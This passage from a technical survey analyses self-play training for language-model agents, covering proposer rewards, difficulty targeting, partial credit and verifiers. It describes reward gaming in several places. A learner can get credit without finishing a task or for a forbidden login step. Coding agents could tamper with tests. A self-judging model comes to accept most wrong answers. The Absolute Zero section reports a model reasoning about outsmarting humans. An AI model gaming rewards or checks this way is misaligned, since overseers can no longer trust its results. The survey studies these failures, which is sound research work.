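$$R^{\text{proposer}} = \big(1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|\big) + 0.3K + 0.3\,|\mathcal{A}|$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of eight attempts in which the frozen learner succeeds, $K$ is the number of distinct subtasks, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of distinct kinds of action the proposer used. In AppWorld, using another app counts as another kind of action. The first term is a difficulty reward that peaks when the learner succeeds in half its attempts.

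In a household example from the third round, the proposer opens a cabinet, takes out a plate, cools it in the fridge, records "Cool a plate" as a subtask, and puts the plate back. This takes five kinds of command (go, open, take, cool and move). If the learner succeeds in three of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 2.55. If the learner succeeds every time, the proposer still earns 1.8. Difficulty can contribute at most 1, so using four extra kinds of command adds more to the reward than choosing the ideal difficulty. None of the published comparisons removes the term for variety, so it is hard to tell how much it influences the tasks.

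The learner earns

$$R^{\text{solver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final state matches} \\ \dfrac{\text{subtasks completed}}{K} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If there are no subtasks, a failed attempt earns zero. The plate task has only one subtask, cooling the plate, so under this formula a learner that cools the plate but never puts it back earns 1, the same as for finishing the task. The proposer's prompt makes this more likely because it reserves `finish` for the last step, so the subtasks tend to omit that step.

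### When every attempt fails

Partial credit is meant to make reward collapse less common. With a reward of only 0 or 1, a group of $G$ independent attempts collapses if all succeed or all fail. If $p$ is the learner's true chance of success, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.05$ and eight attempts, $0.05^8$ is negligible and $0.95^8$ is 0.663, so about 66% of groups provide no signal. With the 16 attempts that Liu and colleagues use in training, the figure is 44%. Reducing it by adding attempts takes more compute as tasks get harder. At $p = 0.01$, it takes 299 attempts per task to bring the figure below 5%.

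Suppose failed attempts now earn partial credit, and let $\tilde{q}_j$ be the probability that a failed attempt completes exactly $j$ subtasks. If all $G$ attempts fail, the group collapses only if they all complete the same number of subtasks, which has probability $\sum_j \tilde{q}_j^{\,G}$. The table applies this to eight attempts at a task with $p = 0.05$, using invented figures for the failed attempts.

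| Reward and behaviour of failed attempts | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 66% |
| Three subtasks: 90% of failures complete none, 10% complete one | 29% |
| Three subtasks: 50% complete none, 30% one, 20% two | 0.3% |
| One subtask, which every failure completes | 100% |

In the second row, the chance that all eight fail without completing a subtask is $(0.95 \times 0.9)^8$, or 29%, so even a little variation among the failures helps a lot. The last row is the plate problem again, where all attempts earn 1 and partial credit erases the signal that the occasional success would have given. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that a failed attempt can earn as much as a success, and that partial credit doesn't always make collapse less likely overall.

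With partial credit, about 22% of attempts in AppWorld earned no reward by the end of training, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks. These figures count single attempts rather than whole groups, so they are only indirect evidence about collapse.

### Results against human-written tasks

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14% | 7.03% | 25.15% |
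| Self-Challenging | 66.40% | 35.69% | 51.93% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07% | 42.92% | 59.67% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71% | 49.63% | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57% | 63.26% | 69.20% |

Explorer-Zero achieved 84% to 92% of the improvement that reinforcement learning on human-written tasks did. That is far better than EXIF's results in the shop, although the environments and models differ. In AppWorld, the remaining three-point gap is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations of one model. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which could vary more.

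Models trained first through self-play and then on human-written tasks performed best, scoring 13.63 points higher in ScienceWorld than models trained only on human-written tasks. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because the self-play stage added 200 steps. A fairer comparison would have spent those extra steps on more human-written tasks.

### Which part of the method helps

Liu and colleagues tested two simpler versions. In the first, a one-shot proposer writes tasks from a description of the environment, and the most common final state among the learner's attempts is treated as correct. In the second, an interactive proposer explores the environment and saves a final state, but records no subtasks.

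| Version | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ScienceWorld | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot proposer | 59.29% | 4.80% | 29.46% |
| Interactive proposer | 65.71% | 24.70% | 45.83% |
| Interactive proposer with subtasks | 84.29% | 42.92% | 59.67% |

In ScienceWorld, the one-shot version scored below the untrained model. Acting first helps there, but the interactive version changes both where the tasks come from and how the program checks them, so either change could explain the benefit.

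Adding subtasks also rewards the proposer for building multi-step tasks and gives the learner partial credit. Liu and colleagues point out that their ablation doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. Training two learners on the same multi-step tasks and giving only one of them partial credit would isolate it. Adding subtasks helped most on complicated AppWorld tasks, which fits the reward-collapse explanation, but practice on more complicated tasks could produce the same pattern.

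The experiment also lacks a version with a frozen proposer, so it can't show whether training the explorer helped. Without subtasks, Explorer-Zero scored lower than Self-Challenging in both ScienceWorld and AppWorld, even though Explorer-Zero's proposer was learning and Self-Challenging's was frozen. This gives some reason to doubt that the training helped. Explorer-Zero's advantage over the older method therefore seems to depend on the subtasks, which a frozen model could also record.

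After training, the proposer in AppWorld explored for about 7 turns before declaring a task, down from 14, and the share of its tasks that passed the filter rose from about 45% to 80%. Later steps in its tasks more often used information from earlier ones, such as an address looked up before placing an order. But the tasks also became narrower. The share that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, although the prompt describes such tasks as the most valuable and the reward favours using more apps. The tasks narrowed even more in a version without the subtask reward.

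### Rules that people still write

The learner trained without human-written tasks, but the proposer had detailed instructions. Its prompts explain the available actions, suggest how many to take and give examples of suitable tasks. One ALFWorld example is to heat an apple and put it on the countertop. In ScienceWorld, the prompt says that every task concerns one main object and that the description should begin by telling the learner to focus on it. This looks like knowledge of the benchmark's task format. No version in the ablation removes it, so the ablation doesn't measure how much it helps.

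People also decided which differences between states to ignore. In the two text environments, moving one apple counts the same as moving another. In AppWorld, the program checks only apps that the proposer changed and that the task mentions. Other rules identify repeated subtasks by checking whether two have the same effect and similar wording. These rules miss some mistakes. In one published example, the proposer records logging in as a subtask, which its prompt forbids, and the filter accepts it. The learner can then earn partial credit just for logging in.

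The method also works only if a program can reset the environment to the same starting point and can save and compare its states. This is possible in simulators but generally not on the live web, where *NNetNav* collected some of its data.

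## Keeping tasks at the edge of the learner's ability

A task can be feasible, clearly described and correctly checked, but still too easy or too hard to teach the learner anything. Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward is highest for tasks that the learner solves in half its attempts. Other methods aim for harder tasks or use a different measure, and experimental results differ on how much these approaches help.

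### How much a task can teach

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are therefore

$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The average absolute advantage at solve rate $p$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 at a solve rate of 0.5, 0.6 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. At 0.1, the rare success gets an advantage of +3, so training reinforces a solution that the learner seldom finds. At 0.9, the rare failure gets −3, so training mostly removes an occasional mistake. The two signals are equally strong, but the learner has much more room to improve on the harder task.

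A difficulty reward can follow the strength of the signal, as $1-|2p-1|$ roughly does in Explorer-Zero, or it can favour harder tasks. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues chose harder tasks:

$$R^{\text{proposer}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Solve rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure | 0% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 0% |
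| Reward that peaks at one half | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero's average reward when eight attempts estimate the solve rate | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

When the reward peaks at a solve rate of one half, a task the learner almost always solves is worth as much as one it almost never solves. Absolute Zero's formula favours tasks the learner can only just solve, somewhat like the time-based reward that Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave their explorer. In practice, this preference for hard tasks is milder, because Zhao and colleagues estimate the solve rate from eight attempts. At a true solve rate of 0.1, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the proposer then earns nothing. For a true solve rate $p$, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which peaks at $p \approx 0.26$.

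Neither formula separates difficulty from luck, so a method needs some other way to keep out guessing games such as predicting coin flips.

### Absolute Zero's three kinds of task

Absolute Zero, published in May 2025, limits guessing games by restricting what a program may contain. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the program replaces each number in a list according to a fixed table and adds up the results, so the input [4, 1] gives 7. Three kinds of task can come from this program:

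- In deduction, the learner sees the program and the input [4, 1], and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, the learner sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it. Both [4, 1] and [3, 0, 2, 4] count as correct.
- In induction, the learner sees a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. Its program must also work on pairs that it hasn't seen.

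Absolute Zero rejects programs that crash, give different outputs on two runs, or use a banned module. The banned modules include those for random numbers, dates and hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is very hard to predict.

Absolute Zero starts training from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives six earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The learner gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, whereas GRPO compares it with the average for a group of answers to the same task. A task that the learner never solves can therefore still change the weights, but it only makes the failed answers less likely and doesn't show what a better one would be.

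Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score in the table is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
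| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The 7B coder model finished 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Among the coder models, the overall gain grew with size, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that scaling helps. But the trend comes entirely from mathematics, since the coding gains of 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points didn't rise steadily with size. The 14B model also started out worse at mathematics than the 7B one, so some of its large gain may be ability it already had but didn't show on the tests.

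Training the proposer made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B just as the learner and only prompted it to propose tasks, its overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8. Variety may therefore matter more here than a reward for difficulty, although differences this small could partly be noise.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed several worrying passages in the Llama model's reasoning. In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A strange sentence is little evidence that a small model has such an aim, or that self-play gave it one. But the reward depends only on the answer and its format, so training does not discourage such reasoning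 and can continue without anyone reading it.

### Agent0 and the value of a tool

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward that peaks at one half, but without a true solve rate. A proposer (the "curriculum agent") and a learner (the "executor agent") start from the same Qwen3 base model and are trained in turn. The learner can write and run Python code and use the result in its reasoning. It answers each question ten times, and the share of answers that match the most common one replaces $p$. A question therefore counts as too easy if all ten answers are the same, even if they are wrong. R-Zero uses voting in a similar way.

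The proposer also earns a bonus each time the learner uses its tool, up to four times per answer, and loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Xia and colleagues expect a cycle in which the tool makes the learner stronger, and the proposer then has to write harder questions that need the tool. The learner trains only on questions whose agreement is close to one half. Updates are weaker when agreement is low, because the most common answer is then more likely to be wrong.

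Agent0 raised Qwen3-8B's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.2 to 58.2, which Xia and colleagues report as an 18% improvement. But giving the untrained model the tool raised its score to 53.2, so training accounts for 5.0 of the 9.0 points. On the 4B model, the tool alone added 1.6 points and training added another 8.3. These results are good evidence that the whole loop helps, but they don't show how much the difficulty reward contributed.

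### Regret

When the learner never solves a task, the solve rate doesn't show whether the task is impossible or just too hard for now. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, address this with regret, the difference between the best result possible in a situation and the result that the learner got. Their method, PAIRED, trains one network to design mazes and two agents to solve them. The second agent's result stands in for the best possible one, so the designer's reward for a maze $e$ is

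$$\text{Regret}(e) = U_e(\pi^{\text{second}}) - U_e(\pi^{\text{learner}})$$

where $U_e$ is the return that each agent gets in that maze. The second agent also earns this regret as its reward, while the learner trains to reduce it.

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, or for a maze that both solve equally well. Suppose finishing a maze is worth 1 point, minus 0.01 for each step. If the second agent finishes a short maze in 10 steps and a long one in 40, and the learner fails at both, the regret is 0.9 for the short maze and 0.6 for the long one. Like Sukhbaatar and colleagues' explorer, the designer therefore does best with the easiest task that the learner can't yet do.

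Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's learner solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of its attempts and another called Maze in 18%. A learner trained against a designer rewarded only when the learner failed solved them in 10% and 0% of its attempts, and one trained on randomly placed walls solved neither.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that, at an equilibrium where the designer and the second agent coordinate perfectly, the learner minimizes its worst-case regret. The proof treats the designer and second agent as one player in a zero-sum game against the learner. In real training, the second agent is also still learning, so both agents may fail at a solvable maze. The estimated regret is then zero, and the designer gets no reward for setting that maze. Like Du and colleagues' method, PAIRED needs two agents that perform differently.

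### Hints and generated environments in SPADE

SPADE makes two identical copies perform differently by giving one of them a hint. Liu, Yu and colleagues have the proposer write an environment as a Python program that specifies how the environment starts, how it responds to each action and when the learner earns a reward. The proposer also writes a hint of a few sentences, which may contain a strategy but not the exact answer. The learner then makes 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without it. In one audio-tuning environment, the average return was 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the regret, which is the difference between the two, was 0.35.

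Regret alone would be a poor reward. It is highest when the learner always fails without the hint and always succeeds with it, but SPADE trains the learner on attempts without the hint, and it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail in the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore give regret a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on the solve rate without the hint, with full reward between 40% and 60% and less outside that range. For the 4B and 8B models, the estimated regret was often negative, which means the learner did worse with the hints. Both models still improved, so the solve rate was probably the more useful part of their reward.

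SPADE raised the average score of the largest model in the experiment, which has 30 billion weights, from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight reasoning and coding benchmarks. Training the same model on hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty raised it only to 53.0. Most of SPADE's improvement was on puzzles similar to the generated games, while scores on competition mathematics rose by about one point. A separate version, which used simulated tools for training, raised the model's average on three tool-use benchmarks from 53.3 to 61.1.

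The environments also became harder over time. Early in training, 25% of the physics environments printed the relevant formula in their opening message, and by the end only 5% did. But difficulty remained hard to control. Even late in training, only about a third of the environments the proposer could have supplied were valid and had a solve rate between 20% and 80%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

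| Version of SPADE, 30B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full method | 58.3 |
| Different difficulty reward, based on recent results | 55.9 |
| No documents to draw on | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| No memory, and an untrained proposer | 40.5 |
| Environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

Training the proposer made a difference of 12.7 points between the two versions without memory. With an untrained proposer, the learner ended up worse than if it had not trained at all. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer added only 1.4 points. The effects may differ because of what the proposer has to write. Most capable models can write a short Python function of reasonable difficulty, but a whole game with working rules, rewards and checks is much harder to get right.

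The documents help keep the environments varied. Without them, the proposer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A difficulty reward alone doesn't prevent this, because the proposer can keep earning a good reward for a repeated task until the learner masters it.

### Hard tasks may not be worth learning

As with Sukhbaatar and colleagues' explorer, a reward for difficulty alone doesn't favour useful tasks. A program with ten pointless conditions might be as hard to follow as an elegant algorithm, but practice with it may not help with anything else. To address this, *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer real problems as targets. The targets are 146 programming-contest problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed in all of 100 attempts, both before and during several runs of ordinary reinforcement learning.

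The proposer sees one of these targets and writes an easier version. Its reward peaks at a solve rate of 0.5, and the task enters the training set only if the rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then makes the easier version harder without seeing the target, and its reward for this step peaks at a solve rate of 0.1. Hiding the target is meant to make the proposer build on what the learner can already do rather than copy superficial features of the target.

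In one example, the target problem uses a grid with magnets. A person in iron armour can walk around it but gets stuck on any square next to a magnet, and the program has to find how many squares the person can reach from the best starting point. The easier version asks for the largest connected open area in a maze, which is a sensible first step. The harder version adds diagonal connections and more complex walls but omits the rule about getting stuck that makes the original unusual. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that models asked for a harder task often add constraints and don't always identify the underlying idea.

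On 216 newer contest problems, GASP solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero's published model. The difference is only five or six problems, and Jana and colleagues used the same test problems to pick the best version from each run. Reinforcement learning on 601 real problems reached 33.1%, and combining it with GASP reached 34.5%. Guidance therefore seems to help a little, but it reintroduces human-written problems.

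Three GASP runs together solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once in 100 attempts. Absolute Zero's model solved none, but that comparison means little because Jana and colleagues excluded every problem that model could solve when choosing the targets. Reinforcement learning on the targets themselves, which is a better comparison, also solved none. GASP's progress was unsteady, and a later version of the learner often failed a target that an earlier one had solved. A variant that skipped the easier tasks solved only two targets.

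### A moving target for the proposer

A proposer that trains on the learner's results also has to keep up with a learner that is changing. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that this makes training unstable. In their simplified model, the learner has ability $\phi$, a task has difficulty $d$, and the solve rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-d)}}$$

The proposer aims for tasks that the learner solves half the time, so the ideal difficulty equals the learner's ability. Suppose the learner's ability is 0 and the tasks have a difficulty of 0.5. The learner solves 38% of them, so the proposer learns to write easier tasks. But if the learner's ability rises to 1 in the meantime, it would solve 62% of the same tasks, and the proposer should have made them harder.

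This reversal happens only when the learner's improvement is larger than the proposer's error. The proposer can also correct itself in the next round, so it may lag behind without training necessarily breaking down. Fan, Ye and Lin also reran R-Zero and found a similar pattern. The third proposer's questions were harder than earlier ones, the fourth's were easier for every version of the learner, and the fifth's were harder again. This was a single run, so the pattern could have other causes.

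DARC trains the proposer first, against a fixed copy of the original model. The proposer receives a document and a target solve rate $\tau$ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Its reward for a question is $1-|p-\tau|$, where $p$ is the fixed copy's actual solve rate. If another model judges that the question isn't based on the document, the reward is −1 instead. The trained proposer then writes a fixed set of questions, and the learner trains on them from easy to hard.

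DARC raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 10.9 points across three base models. In Fan and colleagues' tests with the same documents, DARC scored 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than SPICE, which trains the two roles together. Separate training may not explain the whole difference, because DARC also takes its answers from a copy of the learner that can read the document. Without this feature, the 4B model's mathematics average fell by 1.7 points. Replacing the trained proposer with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model lowered scores by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 on general questions, about the same drop as Absolute Zero had with an untrained proposer.

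Other models can also use a fixed set of questions. Questions written by the 4B model's proposer raised an 8B model's mathematics average from 63.3 to 70.9. But difficulty measured against the original model becomes outdated as the learner improves. In SPADE, the learner that trained on GPT-5.5's fixed environments peaked at about step 175 of 400 and then got worse. DARC's approach therefore seems best suited to fairly short runs. A longer run would probably need new questions whose difficulty is measured against a newer copy of the learner.

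### Advice instead of a number

EXIF uses written advice instead of a difficulty reward. A solve rate of 0.2 shows that a task is hard, but reading the learner's attempts can show why. Advice also requires few attempts. In the shop, EXIF's learner makes only 50 per round, whereas SPADE's makes at least 32 for every environment.

EXIF can work with such rough guidance partly because its learner imitates trajectories, so it can learn something even from a task it would always fail. With reinforcement learning, the proposer needs a better estimate of what the learner can do.

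The small benefit of training the proposer in Absolute Zero and DARC suggests that a prompted model with good advice might do nearly as well on simple tasks. SPADE's results make this less likely for complicated tasks. None of these experiments directly compares advice with a difficulty reward, but SPADE's memory has features of both. It puts earlier environments with high regret into the proposer's prompt, along with their scores, so the proposer can write variations on what the learner still finds hard. Removing the memory lowered performance by 5.1 points, even though the proposer was still training on its reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues leave open whether a proposer would do better by changing its weights or building up this kind of experience in its prompt.

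## Checking the work without human labels

A difficulty reward depends on an accurate solve rate, which in turn depends on the verifier. Verifiers can work without human labels, but some are more independent of the model than others. A proof checker follows fixed rules that training can't change. At the other extreme, a model grades its own answers and may well accept its own mistakes. Checking answers against tests, documents or majority votes falls between the two.

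### Formal proof

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs to check programs. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The learner writes the program in Rust and the intermediate claims that a proof needs. A tool called Verus then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

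One specification is for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The list must not be empty, no number in it may exceed the program's output, and at least one must equal that output. Ordinary tests would try the program on only a few lists, so it could pass without solving the general problem. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers but is tested only on whether 3 is prime. A program that answers "yes" for 3 and "no" for everything else would pass.

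Let $Y_x$ be the set of programs that really meet specification $x$, and $Z_x$ the set that the verifier accepts. A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct programs and complete if it accepts all of them:

$$\text{sound: } Z_x \subseteq Y_x \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } Y_x \subseteq Z_x$$

Tests are generally unsound, meaning they can accept incorrect programs. The verifier Verus avoids this problem, assuming it has no bugs of its own, but it rejects some correct programs because it can't find a proof for them. GRPO would train the model to produce those correct programs less often, so Wilf and colleagues instead use supervised fine-tuning on only the programs Verus accepts.

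A proof also can't show that the specification describes the intended task. If the proposer left out the condition that the output must be in the list, a program could always return the largest number the computer can store, and Verus would accept it.

The experiment started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 274 specifications. In each round, the proposer saw earlier specifications, labelled by how often the learner had solved them, and wrote new ones. The table shows how often the learner's first attempt succeeded on two sets of problems it had not trained on.

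| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, but a prompt with 50 worked examples | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Verified solutions to the 274 specifications | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full method, with new specifications | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Full method, without checking solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

In this experiment, correct solutions mattered more than well-chosen difficulty. Without the proof check, training on the new tasks barely improved MBPP scores and lowered HumanEval scores. Removing the difficulty labels from the proposer's prompt lowered each score by only about two points.

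They did not guarantee useful practice, though. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the MBPP score rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed at about 14%.

### Software tests

Few real programs have a formal specification, but many have tests. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses these tests to train one model in two roles. In the first role, the model explores a code repository, works out how to run the tests, inserts a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. In the second role, it sees the broken code and what was removed from the tests, and has to repair the code so that the original tests pass.

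For example, the proposer might take a working calendar program, delete the code for leap years and remove the test for 29 February. The learner would then see that test and have to restore the behaviour it describes. The task is certain to have a solution because the original code passed the test. An explorer would have to reach the goal itself to get the same guarantee.

The proposer can still describe its bug badly, so a program checks each one by running the tests:

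- Enough tests must pass on the original code and fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of the failing tests must pass after the proposer weakens them, which shows that the weakening hides the bug.
- For every file that the proposer changed, restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass. This excludes changes that have nothing to do with the bug.

To stop the learner from cheating, the program also restores the original test files before grading, so editing the tests doesn't help. It deletes the repository's history, where the learner could find the original code.

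For a learner that repairs the bug in a share $p$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$R^{\text{proposer}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wei and colleagues adapted this reward from Absolute Zero's, but it favours hard tasks more strongly. The reward is 0.82 for a bug that the learner repairs one time in ten, and only 0.1 for one that it repairs half the time. Failed repairs also become new tasks, in which the learner starts from code that contains both the original bug and its own mistakes. These combined bugs are probably closer to the ones programmers make than large deletions are.

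Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it also outperformed reinforcement learning on problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. The benchmarks describe their problems in words, while the self-play learner had trained only with tests, so the skill carried over to a different kind of instruction. With a plain prompt, the proposer settled into trivial one-line bugs. Training worked better when it was prompted to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes.

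Tests leave the gap that Wilf and colleagues point out, because a learner could make the calendar work only for the one leap year in the test. The rest of the test suite makes such shortcuts harder, but how much harder depends on how thoroughly the repository's programmers tested their code.

### Documents that only the proposer has seen

For questions about the world, the check can come from a document. In *Search Self-play*, one model plays both roles and both can use a search engine. Each training step works as follows:

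1. The program draws an answer from a fixed list, such as "Dr. Will Boyd".
2. The proposer searches for facts connected to the answer and writes a question that leads to it.
3. The program discards questions that are very short, contain the answer or involved no searching.
4. The learner tries to answer from the proposer's search results, without searching. The program adds some unrelated documents to these results. If the learner gets the answer wrong, the program discards the question.
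5. The learner makes several new attempts at each remaining question. It can now search, but doesn't get the proposer's documents. Each correct answer earns 1.
6. The proposer earns $1 - p$, where $p$ is the learner's solve rate. GRPO updates the model on the learner's attempts, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, updates it on the proposer's.

Without step 4, the proposer could earn the full reward by writing questions with wrong reference answers. The step works because a copy of the model given the right documents should find a fair question easy, even if finding those documents is hard. It does not exclude questions that the learner never answers correctly in step 5, which earn the proposer the most reward but give the learner no training signal under GRPO.

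Some bad questions can also pass the check. Suppose the proposer asks for a doctor who worked in Texas, and its documents are all about Will Boyd. The learner would name Boyd in step 4, but in step 5 it might find another Texan doctor and get no reward for a reasonable answer. The unrelated documents probably help, since they make it harder to guess the answer by picking the name that appears most often. The documents may also contain errors, which the check can't detect. The verifier isn't entirely external either, because a language model decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

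*Search Self-play* reports improvements on all its benchmarks, both for models with no earlier training in search and for agents already trained with reinforcement learning to search. *SearchMaster* (2026) points out that the fixed list of answers restricts what the proposer can ask about. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer instead writes each question from a document in a large collection, and the learner can't see that document. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents.

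### Majority vote in R-Zero

*R-Zero* needs neither documents nor a program to run. The Challenger (the proposer) writes mathematics problems, and the Solver (the learner), which started as the same model, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label $\tilde{y}$, and, as in Agent0, the share of answers that match it stands in for the solve rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}[y_j = \tilde{y}], \qquad R^{\text{Challenger}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - |2\hat{p} - 1| - r_{\text{rep}}\big)$$

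The penalty $r_{\text{rep}}$ is the share of the batch that consists of similarly worded problems. After five training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and R-Zero keeps each one if three to seven of its ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on these problems for 15 steps, receiving a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

Majority voting works well if mistakes are random. Suppose a problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model finds the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 100 attempts picks the right answer about 97% of the time. If the model finds it only 40% of the time, the same vote picks it about 2% of the time. When the model makes a systematic mistake like this, adding votes makes the wrong answer look more certain.

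Take a shirt whose price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. It ends up 4% cheaper, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, but suppose that six of the Solver's ten answers say the price hasn't changed. That becomes the pseudo-label. In training, the Solver makes five more attempts:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (wrong) | 3 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4% cheaper (right) | 2 | 0 | −1.22 |

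Training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. If the Solver gives that wrong answer eight times out of ten the next time, agreement has risen from 60% to 80% while accuracy has fallen from 40% to 20%. The filter would now discard the problem as too easy, so the Solver would have no further chance to correct itself.

How often this happens depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are. *R-Zero* compared samples of these labels with answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base and the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

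| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% |

The two models' estimates differ considerably in level, but both show a steep decline. The problems were getting harder, as intended. Judged by GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's. A Challenger that looks for problems on which the Solver's answers vary will tend to find those on which a vote is unreliable, so the difficulty reward weakens the verifier.

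Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 8B model's score, for example, rose from 48.6 to 52.4 in that round, then to 53.2 and 53.6 in the next two. The base models may have been learning mainly to use abilities they already had, which would take few examples and could work even with many wrong labels. Bad labels don't fully explain the later decline. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, started to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half were. *R-Zero* suggests that training a model only on its own output may also make it less varied or strengthen its biases.

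*Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar pattern using answers that people had checked. In a version that generated problems freely, the accuracy of majority votes fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. A version with a memory of earlier errors did better, reaching 72% on the last round's problems, but more than a quarter of the labels were still wrong.

### A model as the judge

A vote requires short answers that a program can compare. For essays or advice, a model usually scores the answer instead. If the model judges its own answers, self-play can teach it to write answers it will accept without making them better. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on questions whose correct answers were hidden from the judge. The judge accepted about 65% of wrong answers before self-play and 91% afterwards. It accepted about 96% of right answers both times,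 so by the end its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. The model's accuracy barely changed over five rounds.

When the reward came from the known answers instead, the judge did not become more lenient, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes a change of about that size as flat for the self-judging version. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that self-judging inflates scores, but weaker evidence that exact checking would have taught this model much more.

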